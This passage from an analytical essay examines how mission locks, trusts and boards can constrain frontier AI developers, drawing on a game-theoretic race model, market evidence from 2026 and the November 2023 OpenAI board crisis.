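Fried and Reiter answer that investors are unlikely to remove guardians when humanity really is at risk, because few investors would want to, and those who did would fear public criticism or government intervention. This argument works if the danger is obvious, but evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, and people who would profit from its release have a reason to read it favourably. The company's failure can also cost a shareholder no more than her stake, while most of the harm from an accident may fall on people who own no shares.

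How well the trust is protected depends heavily on the size of the majority required to remove it. Fried and Reiter estimated that each of Anthropic's seven founders owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company, or almost 14 per cent together. If votes matched ownership and removal required 85 per cent, the founders could have blocked it with little more than another 1 per cent. If removal required two-thirds, they would have needed about another 20 per cent. Morley and colleagues gave "the increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful" as one reason for raising the undisclosed figure over time.

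The same calculation applies to guardians whom investors have no legal power to remove. Magnum found a way to unseat the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's employees forced most of its board out by threatening to leave. Legal insulation makes guardians harder to remove, so they can insist on costlier precautions, but above some level of cost investors and employees will still resist. A kill switch lowers that level, though it also gives the company an orderly way to deal with guardians who have misjudged the mission.

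Anthropic's listing undid much of what Fried and Reiter liked. They expected a listing to dilute the founders, making it harder for the founders to block the kill switch. Instead, the founders' special votes now protect the trust from outside investors, which brings Anthropic closer to the insulated design that Fried and Reiter warn against.

### Foundations that have controlled companies for generations

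Three companies are a very small sample. Denmark has a much larger one in its industrial foundations. These foundations control commercial companies but govern themselves and have no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and appoints most of its directors, and another foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. As at OpenAI, investors in these companies cannot choose who runs the foundation.

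*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 study by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. Founders tend to hand a company to a foundation once it is successful, and successful companies survive longer anyway, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that guardians who answer to no investor are bound to ruin a company.

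Fried and Reiter reply that these foundations seldom have a reason to fight investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give Novo Nordisk a stable basis and to support medical research, hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It needs the company's dividends to pay for nearly all of this. Fried and Reiter make the same point about Hershey, the American chocolate maker, where a trust that supports a school holds about 80 per cent of the votes. The trustees would breach their duty if they let the company put other goals ahead of profit.

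The reply is persuasive. The Danish evidence shows that a foundation can protect a company from takeovers and impatient shareholders for a very long time, but not that it could make the company give up a profitable product for the public's sake. OpenAI's Foundation has to do both. It also owns 26 per cent of the company, so its grants depend on the share price much as the Danish foundations' grants depend on dividends. This stake makes OpenAI's structure more like a Danish foundation's, and perhaps more durable, but Fried and Reiter expect it to make the Foundation's directors a little less willing to sacrifice profit.

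Their markets also differ from the race to AGI. A brewer that falls a year behind a rival still has its brands, and a drug maker has patents that keep competitors out for years. Both can fund much of their growth from profits, so they don't have to keep selling shares and diluting their foundations' control. A frontier developer needs enormous amounts of outside capital, and its best model may be out of date within months.

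Novo Nordisk has recently been in something closer to a race with the American company Eli Lilly over weight-loss drugs. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground, its foundation pressed for a faster overhaul of the board, and the chairman and several other directors left. The foundation used its power to make the company compete harder. That was consistent with its duty as a guardian funded by dividends, but an AI developer's guardian might have to hold the company back.

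### Developers that were refused a mission lock, dropped one or never had one

After selling itself to Google in 2014, DeepMind sought more independence. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, according to press reports in 2021, partly because they thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. Ben & Jerry's got its guardians because it asked for them as part of its sale, when Unilever still needed its consent, whereas DeepMind was negotiating with a company that already owned it.

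Two people who left OpenAI after the 2023 crisis started companies and were free to choose any structure they liked. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, its former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines. Gioino reports that neither company adopted guardians. This fits Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will do so after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, though the founders may also have wanted to keep control for themselves, as founders ordinarily do.

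Safe Superintelligence chose a different kind of protection when it launched in 2024. It promised to sell no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, which would spare it commercial pressure for as long as investors were willing to wait. Thinking Machines suffered a wave of defections in January 2026. Staff can pressure a company by leaving, whether or not it has guardians, so guardians cannot be the only reason OpenAI's employees had so much power in 2023.

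Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation without a guardian. Press reports in August 2025 revealed that it had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. Few people had noticed the change, and Altman still named xAI as an example of a public benefit corporation in his letter of May 2025.

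## Whether more rivals mean less safety, and whether the field is still crowded

Most arguments about mission locks assume that a developer with close rivals takes more risks than one without. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned that assumption into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and their results mostly support it. A small extension of the model also shows that a mission lock can help or do nothing, depending on the company's position in the race.

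### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

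A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if whichever team wins causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much worse a rival's safe win is for the team than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Even the most hostile team wants to avoid disaster and cuts precautions only to improve its chance of winning.

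Suppose that all capabilities are public, the leader has 0.7, the second team has 0.5, and e = 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.1, and the second team can win with any safety level below 0.4. Winning with a level just under 0.4 is worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while losing is worth nothing, so it overtakes. The leader then has to cut its precautions to get back in front. This continues until the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. At that point the second team could win only by dropping all precautions, which would gain it nothing.

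In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.4.

When µ = 1, the best team's average lead over the second is 1/(n + 1). If e = 1, average safety is therefore 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risk of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. These figures come from a harsh setting, in which a team can make up for even the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning precautions, and they are not forecasts.

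Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know no team's capability, including their own. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for the harsh setting and for a milder one in which skill matters more and enmity is lower.

| What each team knows | 2 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 5 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 2 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
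|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams make the race safer in one case, when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams cut precautions then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. This doesn't hold when capabilities are public, because the leader can see how close its rivals are, and with four rivals there is more often one close enough to worry about.

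Real developers are somewhere in between. Anyone can test a rival's released models, but its unreleased ones are harder to judge.

### A mission lock on only one team

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team has the same level of enmity. They noted that enmity could differ between teams but did not work out the consequences. The following extension keeps their rules and assumes that teams' capabilities are public, but it is not in their paper.

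A mission lock that works as intended should lower a company's e, because a company that puts humanity first should value a rival's safe success almost as much as its own. But the second team overtakes the leader only if the second team's e, multiplied by the leader's safety, is greater than the lead. The leader's e is not part of that condition, so a mission lock on the leader alone has no effect.

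Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the second team has e = 1. The leader ends up at a safety level of 0.2 whether its own e is 1 or 0. A leader with e = 0 does not mind losing in itself, but it still wants to retake first place whenever the rival gets in front, because the rival is then taking fewer precautions than the leader could take and still win.

A lock on the second team helps. If that team's e falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4 without being overtaken. The gain is smaller in a larger field. If a third team with e = 1 is 0.3 behind the leader, the leader can't raise its safety above 0.3 without being overtaken, however benevolent the second team is.

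The result changes if the leader can commit to a safety level in advance. Suppose there are two teams, and the leader, with a lead of 0.2, commits irrevocably to complete safety. The second team can now win with any safety level below 0.8, and it has no reason to go much lower. The leader loses, but the risk of disaster falls from 80 per cent to about 20 per cent. OpenAI made roughly this kind of commitment in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI.

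With five teams, the same commitment changes the winner but leaves average safety at 1/6, because the second team still has to beat the third, and the average gap between those two is also 1/6. This is a better reason to doubt OpenAI's promise in a crowded field than the difficulty of deciding which rival to help.

All of this assumes that a mission lock lowers e. It removes a financial reason for wanting to win, but a guardian may have others. A trustee who owns no shares may still believe that a rival's AGI would give power to the wrong people even if it worked as the rival intended, which would put her e close to 1. Brockman's remark that OpenAI's true mission was not to build AGI itself suggests a low e, while Anthropic's comment about safety from second place suggests a high one.

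### What the model leaves out

In the model, a developer that causes a disaster suffers no more than anyone else. Liability and loss of reputation would change that. Suppose the developer responsible also loses as much as it would have gained from success. With a lead of 1/6 and e = 1, the leader can then keep its safety at 2/3 instead of 1/6. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety just below 1/2, which would make it slightly more likely to lose 1 than to gain 1.

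With liability on that scale, the number of rivals also matters less. Safety would be 5/6 at the average lead for two teams and 2/3 at the average lead for five. But a company can't lose more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit might make it careful about cyberattacks by its models, but much less careful about an accident so destructive that no court would be left to hear the case.

The model also leaves out customers. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. A bank that pays for an AI agent does not want it to delete the accounts, so developers have a commercial reason to take some precautions. They have less commercial reason to guard against harm to people who are not customers, or against dangers that appear only in much more capable models. The same discussion raised the idea of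 adding a government regulator to the model.

Armstrong and colleagues consider a single race, but real developers compete again with every new model. Repetition gives them a chance to cooperate, since each can answer a rival's restraint with its own and punish a rival that rushes. This works only if they can see what the others are doing and expect to compete again. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the whole competition has little reason to protect its reputation for restraint.

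The most important assumption here is that only the first team to finish matters. That fits a technology that gives its first owner a permanent advantage, but not the future Altman described in 2025 when he defended the end of OpenAI's profit cap. If many companies can build AGI and prosper, the second to finish still has a valuable business and less reason to gamble. With public capabilities and µ = 1, average safety is 0.55 for five teams with e = 0.25, but only 0.33 for two teams with e = 1.

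A crowded field can mean that many developers are close together during the race, or that many are still in business at the end. Safety suffers most when the race is crowded but everyone expects a single winner. The profit cap depends much more on the end of the race, because it has no windfall to share out unless a developer earns one.

### How close the developers were in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several developers had models of similar capability. None of the leading paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had kept the lead for long, according to an AFP report on Anthropic's prospectus carried by TechCentral.ie. The report also cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed closed ones by only about four months on average.

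Casey Newton, a technology journalist, gave a somewhat different account in NPR's *Anthropic is preparing to go public. A look at the company's plan* (2026). He said that Anthropic had arguably had the best model for most of the past year or two, though its many competitors were improving continuously. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic led most often but kept losing the lead for short periods. A developer that expects to regain the lead within months can tolerate losing it occasionally, but in the race model, a developer that loses it at the wrong moment cannot regain it.

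Anthropic's valuation also passed OpenAI's for the first time with its $65 billion funding round of May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Over the summer, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 per cent to 45 per cent. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newest one was impressive. Even a short period of weaker models can apparently slow a developer's growth considerably.

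The evidence on prices is mixed, because last year's quality is now very cheap but the newest models remain expensive. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimated that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance had fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 per cent, but in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by only 20 per cent.

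Vercel, which lets software developers send requests to many models, saw the same split. Open models handled more than half of its text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of customer spending there. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work and pay heavily for the best one when quality matters.

That helps to explain Anthropic's profit margin. Newton said the company kept about 85 cents of every dollar it charged for Claude, before costs such as research. A company whose product buyers could easily replace would keep far less. But the margin may not last. Anthropic warned investors that differences between advanced models might narrow, and more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old.

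That figure also implies that if Anthropic held back a finished model for six months, the model would miss the period in which Anthropic's models earn most of their money. By Epoch's estimate, an average open model would have caught up with it about two months before the delayed release. TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits.

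### Who can still afford to compete

Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that nearly all of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments was for computing power and infrastructure, with much of the spending stretching to 2045. AFP's narrower count came to at least $417 billion. It includes only what Anthropic has promised since late 2025 to pay for rented chips and servers, and excludes contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned.

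Rivals were also raising huge sums. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* mentions Meta's plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and a $40 billion deal for SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, to lease chips and servers. A new company could hardly match this spending, but it can build a good model for less by staying a few months behind. The field therefore has a few very rich developers at the front and a larger group close behind.

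The leaders also depend on one another. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI developer, by 2029. So Musk's company earns money when Anthropic does well. In the race model, such contracts should lower e, though only a little if the supplier expects the winner to take everything.

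A shortage of money could still reduce the number of developers. By October, investors were selling AI shares because they doubted that spending on data centres would pay off quickly enough. Anthropic must pay for its fixed commitments even if demand for Claude disappoints. If several developers ran out of money, the richest survivor could become dominant by buying their chips and hiring their staff, without any scientific breakthrough.

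### Whether automated research could produce a single winner

A developer could pull ahead more dramatically by using AI to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that can run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The next stage would be "closing the loop", when agents could build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz says this is the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus.

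Anthropic might soon reach a threshold in its safety policy at which capabilities improve about twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, according to an amended prospectus reported in KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*. Anthropic says this would not yet be full recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly designs and trains its own successors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

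In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus argued that Anthropic had shown only that AI is a useful coding tool, and that AGI will require new ideas as well as better code. He may be right about AGI, but one developer could pull away from the others without it if its tools made its research much faster than theirs.

Faster research does not automatically produce a dominant developer, though. Suppose one company is four months behind another, and each company's pace doubles when its models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and moves at double speed for four months, so its lead grows from four months of ordinary progress to eight. Then the follower reaches the same level and can cover those eight months of progress in four, so it is still four months behind.

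The gap in capability has doubled, but the leader is still four months ahead. To become dominant, it has to use its better models in those four months to do something the follower cannot copy. It might earn enough to buy most of the new chips, or its models might find a method that no rival discovers. It would also pull away if the follower had too few chips to speed up at all. Anthropic currently rents much of its computing power from competitors, so it can hardly cut off their supply.

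Acceleration would also increase the progress a developer gives up by taking time for safety. A leader that spends a month on testing gives up a month of progress at today's pace, and would give up the equivalent of two if the pace doubled. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models could arrive so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that believed the next few months would decide the race would face more pressure than at any time so far.

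### Altman's three endings

Altman discussed the possibility of a single winner with OpenAI's staff in October 2026, 17 months after he described a world of many AGI companies. The Information, a technology news site, obtained an account of the meeting, and other outlets repeated it. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) dates the meeting to the week of 13 October.

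He described three ways the race might end. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect the most powerful systems and monitor computing power. The main developers could merge or work under one organisation, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Or one developer could build an AI that improves itself, gain overwhelming economic power, and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models. He called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

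Altman reportedly favours the international body. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying of the third ending, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. Inc. Russia reports that he said he had included the third ending only for completeness, and that some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support.

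These accounts come from unnamed sources, and they do not show that Altman thinks one company is likely to win. But none of the three endings has many AGI companies competing without a common authority, the prospect he had used to justify removing the profit cap. By October 2026 he thought a single winner was at least plausible enough to include in a talk to his staff.

### What each outcome would mean for the cap and for control

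If many companies build AGI and compete away most of the profit, a cap would seldom limit anyone's return, and the OpenAI Foundation was right to exchange its claim for ordinary shares. Control would still be useful, especially at a company close behind the leader, because a follower that won't cut corners to get ahead makes it easier for the leader to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have each been both leader and follower, so effective mission locks at both would be worth more than one alone, though the nearest rival without one would still limit the benefit.

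If one developer instead gained a long lead well before AGI, it could take more precautions without being overtaken. In the race model, it can take every precaution if its lead is at least e. Its investors would have no better alternative, so they might accept a profit cap, and its employees would find it harder to threaten to leave for an equal competitor. The founders of OpenAI feared that Google would be that developer, and they might have wanted a mission guardian there more than anywhere else.

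The remaining possibility is a close race that ends with one winner, which is the worst kind of race for OpenAI to have entered without a profit cap. If, as in the earlier example, the old caps allowed investors and staff $500 billion in total, and OpenAI eventually paid out $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19.5 trillion under the caps. Its 26 per cent of the shares would instead bring it $5.2 trillion, plus whatever its warrant added. Anthropic never had a cap, but it has contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would receive about $1 trillion from a payout of the same size.

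Control would also matter most in that case, because the winning company's guardian would oversee power that no rival could check. But she would be least free to use that control in the final months of the race, when a short delay could decide who won and her colleagues could tell her, perhaps truthfully, that a more dangerous company was about to win.

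## Whether boards and trusts can use their powers against staff and investors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest legal power by dismissing Sam Altman, then reversed the decision four days later. No other board or trust charged with protecting a frontier developer's mission has openly fought the company's staff and investors, so arguments about whether one can win rely heavily on this case.

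### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI had six directors. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, ran the company. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

On Friday 17 November those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". Altman got the news on a video call, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Brockman resigned that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership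 Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported.

Over the weekend Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, worked to bring him back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* records that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

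By Monday Altman had announced he would lead an AI division at Microsoft. That day 505 employees, more than 70 per cent of the staff, signed a letter quoted in The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here*. They said they would follow him to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated him and Brockman. Gioino puts the eventual number at nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees. Murati was the first to sign, according to the article on Hao's book, and Sutskever signed too, saying he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors, so they still had the legal power to refuse without him.

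On Tuesday the directors agreed to let Altman return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

The old board did get some concessions in return. The letter had demanded that all the directors resign, but one kept his seat. Altman did not regain his seat on the board until March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the affair.

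### What made the threat to leave credible

Employees had a share sale pending, and Altman's dismissal seemed likely to wreck the valuation it depended on, as TIME reported. The sale gave them a financial reason to want him back but only a weak reason to leave, since they could hardly expect a good price for their shares after a mass departure.

Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to quit credible. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $3 million if Altman returns and $1 million if he doesn't. If she has no other job, quitting in protest costs her $1 million and her salary, so the board can reasonably doubt that she will do it. If Microsoft offers her an equally well-paid job, she gives up only the shares. If she also expects most of her colleagues to leave, the shares will soon be worth very little even if she stays, so quitting costs her almost nothing. Each signature on the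 letter therefore made the next person's threat more believable.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would have cost Microsoft its investment. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while making contingency plans (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Those plans put pressure on the board whether or not Nadella demanded anything.

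Like Microsoft, the business-software company Salesforce made OpenAI's researchers an offer, according to Search Engine Journal (2023). TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that companies whose products ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4 model were looking for a backup, and that Anthropic was ready to provide one.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. In a message to staff after his return, published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and some people may have signed because everyone around them had. The directors could have waited to see who left, but if the employees had followed through, there might have been no company left to oversee.

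### Whether the board of a dominant developer could have held firm

OpenAI was probably closer to dominating its field in November 2023 than at any time since. Anthropic had about 300 employees and was "operating comfortably in OpenAI's shadow", according to TheWrap. If a big technical lead were enough to protect a board, OpenAI's board should have been fairly safe.

OpenAI's lead over other developers didn't help because Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff nearly everything they needed to continue their work. Microsoft had money, already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and had rights to OpenAI's technology. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, recalled at the trial that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she found this terrifying. A developer can therefore be well ahead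 of its competitors and still have a partner able to hire away its staff.

Suppose instead that OpenAI had been dominant and had owned its data centres, with no partner holding rights to its models. Employees could still have resigned, and Altman could still have raised money for a new company, but they would have had to start again without the chips or the models. If the board had lost half the staff and spent a year rebuilding, it would still have controlled the leading developer, provided that nobody else was close. In a crowded field, OpenAI might have lost its lead during that year, and the board might have lost much of its influence over how AGI is built.

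So the same four directors would have had a better chance in that world, though success would have been far from certain. They would still have needed someone willing to run the company, and in 2023 they lost the support of both people they appointed to run it.

By that measure, a board would find it harder to resist its staff in 2026 than in 2023. An unhappy researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can now choose among several developers with comparable models and enormous budgets, and none of them needs special rights to her old employer's technology to benefit from her work.

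The nonprofit's board may also have weakened its position before the crisis. Earlier in 2023, Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and improved its financial stake. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up significant value in this deal and in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and had no expertise in valuing OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. This is a good response to the claim about lost value, but it doesn't address how much leverage Microsoft had gained over the board.

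### What the review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024.

The summary OpenAI published attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It says the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. According to the summary, the board acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

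WilmerHale's review also found that the board's announcement of 17 November accurately described why it dismissed Altman, which was that the directors thought he had not been candid with them. People who cite the review in his defence often leave this out. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor's remark that the directors had acted in good faith.

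The review was not fully independent of the dispute. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, and a finding that he should be removed would have restarted the crisis. The findings may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them without the full report. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the report with anyone inside or outside the company or explained how it reached its conclusion.

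### What the former directors said

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund. PYMNTS reported a further claim that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, reported that two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman.

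Witnesses at the 2026 trial described much of this under oath. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event. McCauley described resistance to oversight and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said this worried her more because the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Sutskever said he had been concerned for about a year and had spent months collecting evidence. He called the dismissal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

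Murati's evidence supports both sides. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she wanted him back in 2023 because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and she did not trust the process the board had used to dismiss him.

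Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported. Musk had alleged that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose and his donations, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023.

WilmerHale and the former directors disagree less than they appear to. Directors who meet a few times a year learn about new models mostly from managers. If they stop believing the chief executive, they can no longer judge whether the company is being careful, even if no particular product worries them. Toner's claim about safety processes, if true, describes both a reason to lose trust and a safety problem. Schizer took a similar view of an allegation by Musk's lawyers that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely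 said it needed none. He said that if this happened, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is limited evidence of whether a board could stop a dangerous release, because the board was not trying to stop one and never gave employees a safety reason to take its side. A board or trust that halted one model and published alarming test results might win the support of many researchers. It would also be asking less of employees, who could accept a delay without losing a chief executive they like.

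### Bad execution or a weak structure

The directors made mistakes that had little to do with their legal powers. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. They also put Murati in charge without making sure that she would stand by the decision.

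The OpenAI directors also didn't use the evidence they had. According to the *New Yorker* article, Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages on Altman and Brockman, and sent them to his fellow directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Yet the board asked employees to accept the loss of their chief executive based on one vague sentence. A better-prepared board could have hired a law firm first, briefed Microsoft, secured a successor and published a summary of its findings on the day it fired Altman.

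However, some of these mistakes followed from the structure. A proper inquiry would have meant interviewing executives who reported to Altman, and he would probably have heard about it. He rallied the staff and investors in four days with no warning, and a month's warning would have given him more time to do so. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information have good reason to act in secret, but secrecy makes it hard to win over employees afterwards.

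Altman has described the episode as a failure of governance. In a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he added that the outgoing board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements are accurate. The board's formal powers worked throughout, but it used them to reverse its own decision.

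The failed attempt may also have left fewer people at OpenAI to defend safety. Fried told Gioino that the guardians had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because the directors who cared about safety were gone and Altman was still there. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI was closing her team. But she also described a longer shift from research towards products during her years at the company, which might have led OpenAI to close her team even without a boardroom crisis.

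### Toner's conclusions

Toner came to doubt that companies can govern themselves. In a 2024 *Economist* article, she and McCauley praised sincere efforts in the industry but wrote that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They wanted governments to take an active part.

Toner put more weight on competition in a later interview, SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She said the way the board learned of ChatGPT showed how fast companies make decisions under competitive pressure. The launch, she said, then started a race to the bottom in which companies such as Google skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product. At the trial, by contrast, she took the board's ignorance as a sign that Altman did not want to help it oversee him. Both explanations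 could be true, but they point to different remedies, because a board that replaces a secretive chief executive still leaves his successor facing the same rivals.

She asked companies to disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check their claims. In 2023, auditors could have told the board whether Altman's account of the safety processes was accurate, and a published audit might have persuaded some of the staff, but it would not have stopped Microsoft from offering them all jobs.

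### What guardians have done since 2023

Anthropic's trust has used its power to appoint directors, but slowly. It chose its first director, Jay Kreps, the head of a data company, in May 2024. TIME reported then that the trust would be entitled to appoint a majority of the board that November, but its appointees did not make up a majority until April 2026. If Anthropic kept to that timetable, the trustees went about 17 months without using their right to a majority. Good directors are hard to find, and the trustees may have seen no urgency.

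The trustees also advise on changes to Anthropic's safety policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original rule, which required the board to consult them before approving any change but gave them no veto. If the rule still applied in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, then either the trustees accepted the change or the board went ahead over their objections.

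The most specific report of the Anthropic trustees' influence concerns Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in other companies' software. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited who could use the model and worked with leading cybersecurity companies to get the flaws fixed. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. If they did, they were giving advice, which requires no legal power. Anthropic's managers also had their own strong reasons to be careful, since criminals could have used the model to attack the software that Anthropic's customers depend on.

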